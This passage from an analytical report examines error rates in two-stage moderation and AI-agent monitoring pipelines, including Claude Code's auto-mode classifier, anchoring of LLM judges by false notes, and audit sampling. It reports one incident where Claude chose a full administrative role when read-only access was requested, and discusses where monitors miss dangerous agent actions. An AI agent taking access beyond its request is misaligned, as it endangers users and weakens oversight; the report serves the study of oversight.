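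*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. None of these experiments used moderation decisions, so an operator can't adopt 0.39 or 0.77 as its own figure. But an operator that multiplies standalone rates is assuming a correlation of zero, which looks implausible.

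### Where the shared mistakes come from

Two models can share a mistake because they learned it from the same material. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. On a platform, the two stages may also be trained on the same past decisions. If human reviewers routinely removed football banter as threats, a detector and a language model trained on those removals would both learn to make the same mistake. A test set drawn from the same decisions would then count the mistake as correct.

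A shared policy can cause two otherwise unrelated models to make the same mistake. If the policy bans any statement that a named person will die, with no exception for jokes, both stages can apply it perfectly and still remove the football post. Replacing either model wouldn't help, because the fault is in the policy.

Missing context has the same effect. Suppose 2.5 per cent of harmless posts look like threats to anyone who can't see the replies, and neither stage receives the replies. Each stage also independently misjudges 2.5 per cent of the remaining harmless posts. Each then has a false positive rate of about 5 per cent, and about 2.6 per cent of harmless posts are wrongly marked by both, as with a correlation of 0.5 in the table. The result would be the same even if the two models came from different companies and had entirely different training data.

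Missing information can even be the main cause of misses. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's classifier avoided most of its earlier misses once the researchers told it the relevant limits, with no change to the model.

Still, a second stage can be useful even when it shares a model and nearly all its evidence with the first, as Claude Code's auto mode shows. Many of the first call's false flags there probably come from deliberate caution, and a second call with a more balanced instruction can correct those, but not mistakes caused by information that both calls lack.

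### When the reviewer sees the first verdict

A second stage can also make mistakes because the operator tells it what the first stage decided. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number or judgement on a later one "anchoring".

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on data from a working system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. A small language model had sorted 441 cases into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and got 222 wrong. The researchers asked a larger model, GPT-4.1, to relabel those 222, both with and without showing it the original label.

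| GPT-4.1's answer on the classifier's mistakes | Original label hidden | Original label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Repeats the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |

Showing the label roughly halved the number of corrections. But GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake in two-thirds of cases even without seeing the label, so anchoring accounts for only a small part of the repetition. GPT-4.1 was also correct on only 76 per cent of the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, again without seeing the label. It was therefore right in about 49 per cent of all 441 cases, slightly less often than the classifier. In this system, hiding the label would have prevented some errors, but a second review by GPT-4.1 would have been of little use either way.

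A reviewer that can check the facts for itself can still be anchored by an earlier verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models tools to inspect an AI agent's finished work, for example by running tests or querying a database. They then added a false note claiming that a domain expert had already judged the work a success or a failure. The note led a model to reverse up to 40 per cent of its correct verdicts. In one case, the model confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but failed the agent anyway. In 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the model likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

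In a more detailed test with one of the Claude models, a note asserting that a fault was present influenced the model much more than a request to check for one, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". A note credited to another language model still had substantial influence, though less than one credited to an expert. An operator that has to mention the flag would therefore do better to ask "does this post contain a threat?" than to report that the detector found one.

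On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. A moderation flag usually suggests that something is wrong, and reviewers seem to be more easily swayed in that direction.

### How one mistake spreads

A wrong decision about one post can become a wrong decision about thousands if the platform stores it and applies it automatically. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules. Software converts each image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and can remove any post whose image matches. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes what happened when an image was wrongly added to a bank.

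In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person who lay bleeding. No user reported it. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The user appealed and lost, this time because Meta said the cartoon broke its rule on incitement to violence. Meta later conceded that both decisions were wrong. It told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so if they followed that rule, two people made the same mistake.

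The bank removed the cartoon from other people's posts as well. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98 per cent) won. But each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank, where it went on causing removals. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time the first user's post came down, but Meta still hadn't reviewed the image a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. If Facebook users appeal as rarely as YouTube's uploaders did in 2020, less than 3 per cent of the time, 215 appeals would imply more than 7,000 removals.

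The Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry when appeals against it succeed at a high rate, and that Meta limit how long this takes. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes work on flagging such images for another review and on a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in false positives. A wrong entry might also spread beyond one company. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group, notes that Meta takes part in a hash database that companies share to find terrorist content, though it is unclear whether Meta's own banks include those hashes.

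Account penalties can make one mistake count several times. If a system gives a strike for every removal, a user who posted the cartoon three times could get three strikes from a single wrong entry. If a later reviewer sees the account's record, those strikes will also make the user's next harmless post look more suspicious. After the Board took the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and any resulting strikes and feature limits.

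Retraining can carry a mistake back into the detector, because classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. Suppose the reviewer is a language model that wrongly confirms flags on posts like the football one. The next version of the detector might score such posts at 0.96 instead of 0.8. On a platform that removes everything above 0.95 without review, these posts would then skip the second stage. Wrongly dismissed flags train the detector to leave similar violations alone. In both cases the two stages come to agree more often, which an operator could easily mistake for better accuracy.

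### Making the second stage more independent

The simplest remedy is to withhold the first verdict from the second stage. Brown and colleagues have reservations about this, because the first verdict may be right. They tried a one-line warning not to defer to previous reviews. It cut harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent of the model's correct verdicts, but it also cut helpful reversals, where the earlier verdict led the model to correct its own mistake, from 30 to 12 per cent. They would prefer a model that accepts an earlier verdict only when its own investigation supports it.

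The balance depends on how often the first stage is right. In the 10,000-post example, the reviewer correctly clears 441 harmless posts and wrongly clears 18 violations. If it saw the detector's verdict and reacted as Brown and colleagues' model did without the warning, it would reverse 18 per cent of the 441 correct decisions, adding about 79 wrongful removals. It would also reverse 30 per cent of the 18 wrong ones, catching about five more violations. A real moderation model would have different rates, but the imbalance comes mainly from the reviewer clearing far more harmless posts than violations. Most of a sensitive detector's flags are false, so the operator should hide its verdict from the reviewer.

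A warning is also less dependable than leaving the verdict out. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, a warning prevented the overall loss of accuracy on cases the classifier had got right. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the effect of a low earlier score.

An operator that wants to use the detector's confidence can add it after the reviewer has decided, as Anthropic does when it averages the scores of its probe and its second classifier. The operator can then choose the weight by testing, instead of relying on a language model to correctly weigh a sentence in its instructions.

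Buying the second model from a different company only modestly reduces shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models' errors was only about 0.05 higher for the two same-company pairs than for the other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a larger difference for probes that read models' internal activations: a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, if two reviewers each had a 5 per cent error rate, choosing them from different families would reduce joint errors from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, still six times the rate for independent reviewers.

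Making the second stage more accurate can help more than making it more independent of the first, because two stages can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. If the second stage wrongly marks 1 per cent of all harmless posts as harmful, both stages together can make the same mistake on at most 1 per cent of them, however strongly their errors are correlated.

Giving the second reviewer different evidence addresses causes of error that switching models doesn't. The reply about shin pads, for example, would help almost any competent reviewer, whichever company built it. But more evidence isn't always better, which is why Anthropic withholds a coding agent's own explanations from the classifier that reviews the agent's commands.

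In 2021 Apple planned a system to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos that users uploaded to iCloud, with checks that were independent in several ways. According to Apple (2021), the phone would compare a hash of each photo, called NeuralHash, with a database of known images. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers would check small copies of the matching images with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would examine those that matched again.

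The second hash was mainly a defence against sabotage. Someone could alter a harmless picture to match a database entry under NeuralHash, but the same alteration would be unlikely to produce a match under a different hash. The technology site 9to5Mac published a small test of this idea, in which two images that matched under NeuralHash did not match under CLIP, an image model from OpenAI.

But a second hash would not have prevented the police cartoon's removal. The cartoon matched an image in Meta's bank, so any accurate hash would have confirmed the match. Two hashes that rely on the same database share every mistake in it. Apple had other protections against such mistakes. An image could enter its database only if at least two child-safety organisations, working under different governments, had each submitted it. Human reviewers would also judge what the picture showed, not whether it matched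 an entry.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, as EFF and its supporters had campaigned for it to do. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), the company was concerned that data thieves would exploit the system and that scanning could lead to bulk surveillance. Those objections apply to any searching of people's photos, no matter how independent the two hashes were.

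## How anyone could know the pipeline's error rate

The million-action example assumed that 1,000 of the actions were dangerous. An operator with real traffic doesn't know how many are dangerous. It can count the actions its pipeline blocked and released, but somebody has to check them to find out which were dangerous, and the blocked ones are easier to check.

### Verification bias

Suppose the operator checks only the blocks. It finds 830 dangerous actions among 4,826 blocks, which gives a precision of 17 per cent. But it knows only about the dangerous actions that the pipeline stopped, so recall appears to be 100 per cent. If it also checks the flags that the second stage dismissed, it finds another 104 dangerous actions, and measured recall drops to 89 per cent. True recall is 83 per cent, because there were 66 more dangerous actions that the first stage never flagged.

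Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It is common in medicine, where patients usually have a biopsy only after a suspicious test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan used on 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so their five cancers represent about 50. Three-quarters of those with abnormal scans had one, so their 50 cancers represent about 67. After this correction, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

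The same correction works for a moderation pipeline if the auditor draws separate random samples of upheld flags, dismissed flags and items never flagged.

recall = N(u)v(u) / [N(u)v(u) + N(d)v(d) + N(n)v(n)]

N is the size of a group and v is the share of violations in its sample. The groups are upheld (u), dismissed (d) and never flagged (n). Precision is v(u), so an operator can estimate it without looking at anything the pipeline released. For Claude Code's auto mode, an auditor would need a fourth sample, of actions that never reach the classifier, such as edits in the project folder.

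### How many items to check

| Group in the million-action example | Actions | Dangerous | Expected finds in 1,000 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld flags | 4,826 | 830 | 172 |
| Dismissed flags | 81,023 | 104 | 1.3 |
| Never flagged | 914,151 | 66 | 0.07 |

A thousand checks are enough to estimate precision to within about two percentage points. About one in 780 dismissed flags involves a dangerous action, so a sample of 1,000 would contain one on average and none 28 per cent of the time. Among actions never flagged, only one in 13,900 is dangerous, so a sample of 1,000 would nearly always contain no dangerous actions.

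However, a sample with no violations is only weak evidence that the pipeline misses few of them. If an auditor finds no violations in 1,000 random items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The 914,151 unflagged actions could then include about 2,700 dangerous ones, and the pipeline's recall could be as low as 23 per cent.

Finding a single dangerous action can change the estimated recall drastically. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 actions from each of the two released groups and finds one dangerous action among the dismissed flags. It represents 81 actions, so estimated recall is 91 per cent. If the auditor also finds one among the unflagged actions, it represents another 914, and estimated recall falls to 45 per cent. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity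 of 100 per cent. A single missed case among the patients checked would have reduced it to 70 per cent.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aim for an estimate within 20 per cent of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. When violations are rare, the sample must contain about 96 of them to meet that target. At the rates in the example, an auditor would have to check about 75,000 dismissed flags or 1.3 million unflagged actions. Even at 20 seconds a check, that would take 52 eight-hour shifts for the dismissed flags and more than 900 for the unflagged actions.

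### Sampling by score or severity

An auditor can find more violations with the same number of checks by concentrating on the items most likely to be violations. Suppose a risk score separates 8,000 close calls from the other 73,023 dismissed flags, and the close calls include 80 of the 104 dangerous actions. If the auditor checks 800 close calls and 200 of the rest, they should find about eight dangerous actions, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

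The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each find as one divided by its chance of selection. The auditor checked one close call in ten, so each of the eight finds there counts as ten, for a total of 80. Without this correction, eight finds in 1,000 checks would suggest about 650 dangerous actions among the dismissed flags, six times too many. A find among the other flags would count as 365, so a single unlucky draw could still distort the estimate.

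Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how its software selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. The samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. A small constant added to the score gives low-scoring posts some chance of selection, because no correction can account for posts the software could never select. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the margin of error by 46 per cent, but with overly heavy use the margin was almost three times as wide as with moderate use.

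A poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The loss of precision matters for items that were never flagged, because the first stage will have given low scores to the violations it missed. Using a score from a different model would probably find more of them.

Sampling by severity works the same way. An auditor of a coding agent might check one in ten irreversible commands and one in 1,000 of the others, then count each error found as 10 or 1,000 errors, respectively. The overall estimate remains valid, and the estimate for irreversible commands, where a missed error does the most harm, becomes much more precise.

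### Appeals, reports and other substitutes

Most operators already have figures that look like error rates and cost far less than an audit, most commonly from appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the European Union contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that platforms overturned around 30 per cent of them. As with YouTube's reversals in 2020, this isn't the error rate for all decisions, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

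Reversals are more useful as a minimum for the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. At least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong by the platform's own standard, regardless of who chose to appeal. If the platform had promised an error rate of 3 per cent, it broke the promise, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were undeserved. However, a low count doesn't show that the error rate is low, and a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. Appeals also provide no information about misses.

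User reports can reveal violations the platform missed, but not its wrongful removals. If the same platform later confirms 140,000 reports of violations it had left up, its recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88 per cent. (This limit holds only if the 1,000,000 includes every violation removed, whichever system removed it.) True recall may be far lower, because users don't report violations they never notice or content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that go to violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

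Facebook used to emphasise its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate exceeded 97 per cent. But in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta conceded that this rate does not show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important measure.

A prevalence survey takes a random sample of views and labels the content people saw, so it can find violations that nobody reported. It combines the mistakes of both stages, because it counts a post the detector never flagged the same as one whose flag the second stage dismissed. It can't find wrongful removals, since a removed post gets no further views. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), the company's survey excludes private messages and finds too few examples of very rare violations to give more than an upper limit.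 Outsiders can't easily turn prevalence into recall, because prevalence is measured in views, while removals are counted in posts.

When violations are rare, agreement with expert reviewers has the same flaw as overall accuracy. If an expert who is always right rechecked every first-stage flag in the million-action example, the second stage would agree with the expert 95 per cent of the time, but a second stage that dismissed every flag would agree almost 99 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments. The filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the experts share, such as one written into the policy.

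A test set with known answers gives a miss rate, but the rate depends on which cases the set contains. Auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7 per cent on Anthropic's synthetic data leaks to 81 per cent on Ji and colleagues' server tasks. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent from Apollo Research's attacks as the rate on real traffic. A test set also can't show how common each kind of violation is in real traffic, or include kinds that nobody has thought of.

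### When another model does the checking

Language models can make large audits affordable. At Pinterest, model labels cost about 95 per cent less than human ones, and the company uses them only for measurement, not to take down posts. But when violations are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real violations it finds, even if its error rate is low. If a grader catches every dangerous action but wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless ones, then 1,000 dismissed flags will yield about ten false alarms and one real find. The operator would conclude that the second stage had released about 900 dangerous actions when it had actually released 104.

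A standard formula corrects for this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the grader's false positive rate and r is its recall. The operator has to know f very accurately. If f is really 1.0 per cent, an operator that believes it is 1.1 per cent will get a corrected estimate of 22 dangerous actions, and one that believes it is 0.9 per cent will get 186. Pinterest therefore has people label a random part of each day's sample, selected by the same method as the rest, and gives priority to keeping the grader's false positives low.

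Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

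These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of each had serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

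The flags could also have missed some of the harm. If the safety systems tend to overlook the same things as auto mode's classifier, harm that gets past the classifier is less likely to enter the comparison. Harm that a distracted user approved has not been filtered by that classifier, so the safety systems would probably catch a larger share of it.

The grader might have a similar bias. If it accepts the same weak evidence of consent that usually misleads auto mode's classifier, it will score the actions the classifier missed as requested, and auto mode's 2.4 per cent will exclude them. Grading errors that affected both modes equally would distort the comparison less. If the grader had a 1 per cent false positive rate and 90 per cent recall in both modes, the corrected figures would be 1.6 per cent for auto mode and 6.0 per cent for the other, an even wider gap. Anthropic doesn't name the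 grader or report how often people agreed with it.

Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Some of these differences could have made auto mode look worse, since longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm. The comparison shows that manual approval let serious mistakes through, but it can't establish that auto mode more than halved them. To establish that, Anthropic would need to assign the modes at random, sample all sessions rather than only flagged ones, and have people check some of the grades without knowing which mode each session had used.

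### What companies publish and auditors can inspect

Anthropic published error rates for each stage of auto mode, which is still unusual, as platforms tend to publish figures for the whole system. Meta estimates its precision on Facebook at about 91 per cent from samples of removed content that people label, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties (*Precision*, 2025). To estimate the number of wrongful removals, Meta multiplies the error rate for each type of harm by the number of removals of that type and adds up the results. Separating the types keeps the large number of spam removals from hiding a poor result elsewhere, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Neither figure separates removals that a language model confirmed from those that a detector made alone, and neither covers dismissed flags.

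Pinterest publishes its method but keeps the prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. In the EU, platforms have to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and explain how they calculated them. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. A platform could count every removal that survives appeal as accurate, and would then score better by granting fewer appeals.

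Zornetta (2026) argues that reports like these can inform public policy only if outsiders can reliably verify them. Most outside reviews of Meta's figures have examined its methods and bookkeeping. In 2019 a panel of academics judged Meta's measures reasonable, according to the company's *Getting better at measurement* (2022). A later independent assessment covered the controls on how Meta collects, processes and reports its data, such as computing each figure twice and investigating any difference above 0.1 per cent. An auditor can confirm that these controls work without learning whether reviewers labelled the posts correctly.

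The yearly audits that EU law requires of the largest platforms are broader, but they assess compliance with legal obligations, not how often moderation decisions are wrong. KPMG (2026), itself an auditing firm, found that 79 per cent of the second year's audit opinions were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments, and 6 per cent were negative.

Researchers can also compare a platform's reports with one another, as Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn did for Instagram in *From Reports to Reality* (2025). This method detects problems with the records more readily than problems with the moderation. Suppose an audit implies at most 10,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has reversed 15,000 on appeal. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the two figures most likely cover different sets of removals. If moderation got worse and the audit measured this correctly, the two figures would remain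 consistent.

EU law also gives vetted researchers access to public data from large platforms, though Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, describe shortcomings in the data Meta and TikTok provide. Even complete public data would show only the posts that remain online. Researchers could label a sample of these and estimate how many violations the pipeline missed, as Majumdar and colleagues did for Bluesky. But they couldn't tell which of those violations the detector had flagged and a language model had then cleared.

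Coding agents are easier to test from outside, because anyone with an account can run them on prepared tasks, but outside testers can't sample other people's sessions. To measure the second stage's misses on real traffic, an auditor would need the operator's log of dismissed flags, with each item as the reviewer saw it. If the operator deletes those records once a flag is dismissed, nobody can do the audit later.

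## Whether a human reviewer would do better, and what oversight remains

An operator that has measured its pipeline still has to choose what to compare the result with. Claude Code's auto mode lets through 17 per cent of real actions that go beyond the user's request. That is better than an engineer who clicks "approve" without looking would do, but worse than one who reads every command. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

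The argument for giving the second review to software has four premises:

1. People who review flags in large numbers miss many violations.
2. Automated reviewers miss fewer.
3. The more accurate reviewer should make the decision.
4. People can oversee the system as a whole instead of deciding each case.

Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's early community standards and later worked on safety policy at OpenAI, made much of this argument in a talk at Harvard in March 2024. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, he blamed the poor results of human moderation on low pay, inadequate training and the trauma of the work, and proposed language models as a solution. The evidence for the models was weaker then. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced moderators.

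### What 1,053 testers let through

The best evidence that people miss a lot comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which had a product to promote. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command appeared only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

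| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6 per cent) and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic published these four counts, and subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked. If an objection from either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent), only six more than auto mode alone.

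If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They blocked six, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too, but those are the ones an operator would most want a human reviewer to catch.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones. But fatigue explains only part of the low block rate, since testers early in a session were already approving about five dangerous commands in six. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares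 different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### Testers, owners and careful reviewers

Unlike engineers working on their own project, the testers didn't know which folder held the only copy of the data, and they wouldn't have to deal with the loss if it disappeared. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command in a vendor's test environment couldn't hurt anyone. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive if it had any effect.

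Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so the testers' score cannot be distinguished from that of people who rejected 13.6 per cent of all prompts at random.

Some evidence suggests that careful people catch things the classifier misses. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's set, and an employee may have refused some of those nine. But the set omits actions that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share the employees caught.

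One reply is that few users are this careful. Anthropic supports this by noting that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would also approve most prompts if few were dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. About 62 per cent of users had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review.

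Claude Code also asks users to approve plans describing what it intends to do. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. A plan usually comes before the work begins, in ordinary language, and concerns something on which the user has an opinion. A permission prompt interrupts the work, perhaps after many earlier prompts, to show a line of code that is nearly always harmless.

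However, users also reject plans simply to ask for different ones, so a rejection needn't mean that the user saw any danger. If 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands need changes, a user who read both with equal care would reject them at those rates. The comparison is still useful for deciding where to ask for human attention. Someone who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" might approve a cryptic deletion command without a thought, but could easily object to a plan that said "delete the old branches from the team's server" because they had meant only the copies on their own computer.

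For social media platforms, the main objection to the first premise is that the operators created the conditions in which reviewers miss so much. Just Security points out that the companies could have employed moderators directly, paid them better and given them proper counselling and careers. Reviewers who get 20 seconds per post also make mistakes they might avoid with two minutes. In Levi and colleagues' video test, the professional reviewers outscored every model, though the test treated their own labels as the correct answers.

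Operators can answer that careful review of everything was never available at the price, which was already about 65 cents a video in that test, so they have to compare a model with the human review they would actually pay for. This is reasonable, but it turns the premise into a claim about budgets. A company that announces that its models beat its human reviewers is comparing the models with people whose working conditions it set. Having people in the process also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Bluesky uses both people and software, yet Majumdar and colleagues judged about 16 per cent of the posts in their sample of its moderated posts to be safe.

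### Where software misses more

Auto mode did much better than the testers, and Meta says its models find 10 per cent more violations than its reviewers. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A person on their fiftieth prompt could easily have approved the command, because it did set up access to billing data, as requested.

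But these results are averages over particular sets of cases. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, recognised practically none of the reclaimed uses. Other systems recognised them reasonably often but still tended to treat them as hateful. Better language comprehension wouldn't fix this second fault, because it occurs even when the model has recognised the reclaimed use. It also affects the people a rule against slurs should protect.

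Defenders of automated review can reply that an operator who learns of such a weakness can rewrite the instructions, or send posts containing these words to reviewers who know the community. A hurried moderator from outside that community might do no better than the model. *Policy Over Purpose* can't settle that, because it treats human labels as the correct answers. But this defence covers only weaknesses that somebody has looked for. Auto mode's miss rate was several times higher on Ji and colleagues' server tasks than on Anthropic's own collection, so Anthropic's figure would not have helped people doing that kind of work. To show that the model misses less than people do, an operator needs both to judge the same items, and needs to compare the results separately for each important kind of case.

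### Whether the more accurate reviewer should decide

When a decision has a right answer, it is hard to object to letting the more accurate reviewer make it, whether that reviewer is a person or a model. If an agent deletes a user's files, knowing that a person approved the command doesn't help the user.

Huang objects that many moderation decisions have no agreed right answer. Even judges with months to consider a case disagree about speech. By his count, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, with dissents in 26 of them, and seven were decided by one vote. On a platform with users from many cultures, an accuracy score for such cases mostly measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels. Huang therefore separates easy cases, which call for accuracy, speed and openness, from hard ones, where whether a decision is acceptable depends on the quality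 of the reasons and whether the affected users had a chance to take part.

This is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but a weak one for human review as platforms have practised it. A moderator with 20 seconds to decide doesn't give reasons or hear from the user. A language model can explain every removal and take account of the user's reply, and Huang counts both among the better uses of the technology. But the explanations are only useful if they are honest, and Liu and colleagues' results show that their honesty depends on how the operator trains the model.

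Replacing human moderators with a model that is given a written policy also means that people do less of the work of deciding what a rule means, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026). The paper argues that the model bases its answers on past language instead of how a community talks now. Suppose a gaming forum bans "harassment", and its members start using a new phrase that some find funny and others find cruel. Human moderators have to discuss whether the ban covers it. A model will return an answer for every such post, and the rule's meaning may change without anyone noticing. An operator can prevent this by sending cases that the policy doesn't settle to the people who write it, as the escalation system of Bachar and colleagues does, though that system still depends on the model to recognise those cases.

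### Green's case against relying on human review

People who distrust automated decisions often ask for a human to check each one. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend such checks. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies all rest on the unsupported assumption that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes.

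The evidence he collects points the other way. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the software had recommended for release. Letting people overrule software doesn't help much if they do it in the wrong cases. Explanations can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in wrong recommendations.

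Green also argues that an ineffective human check does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. His example is Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which doubted the accuracy of a risk score but let judges use it in sentencing if they exercised their own discretion. It then upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. Similarly, a platform whose users complain about a poor detector could add an employee who confirms each ban in ten seconds. The detector would be no better, but the company could now tell users that a person makes the final decision. Green adds that the employee may also end up taking the blame.

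Green wrote about people in government who see an algorithm's output and then decide. He considers much of his analysis relevant elsewhere, but it applies only partly to a pipeline in which no person sees most of the cases. He also rejects the conclusion that software should simply run alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human checks work. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Green would accept mostly or wholly automated decisions where the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people, however good the algorithm is. His distinction resembles Huang's between easy and hard cases, and it supports replacing human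 reviewers for easy flags but not for hard ones.

### Newer evidence on automation bias

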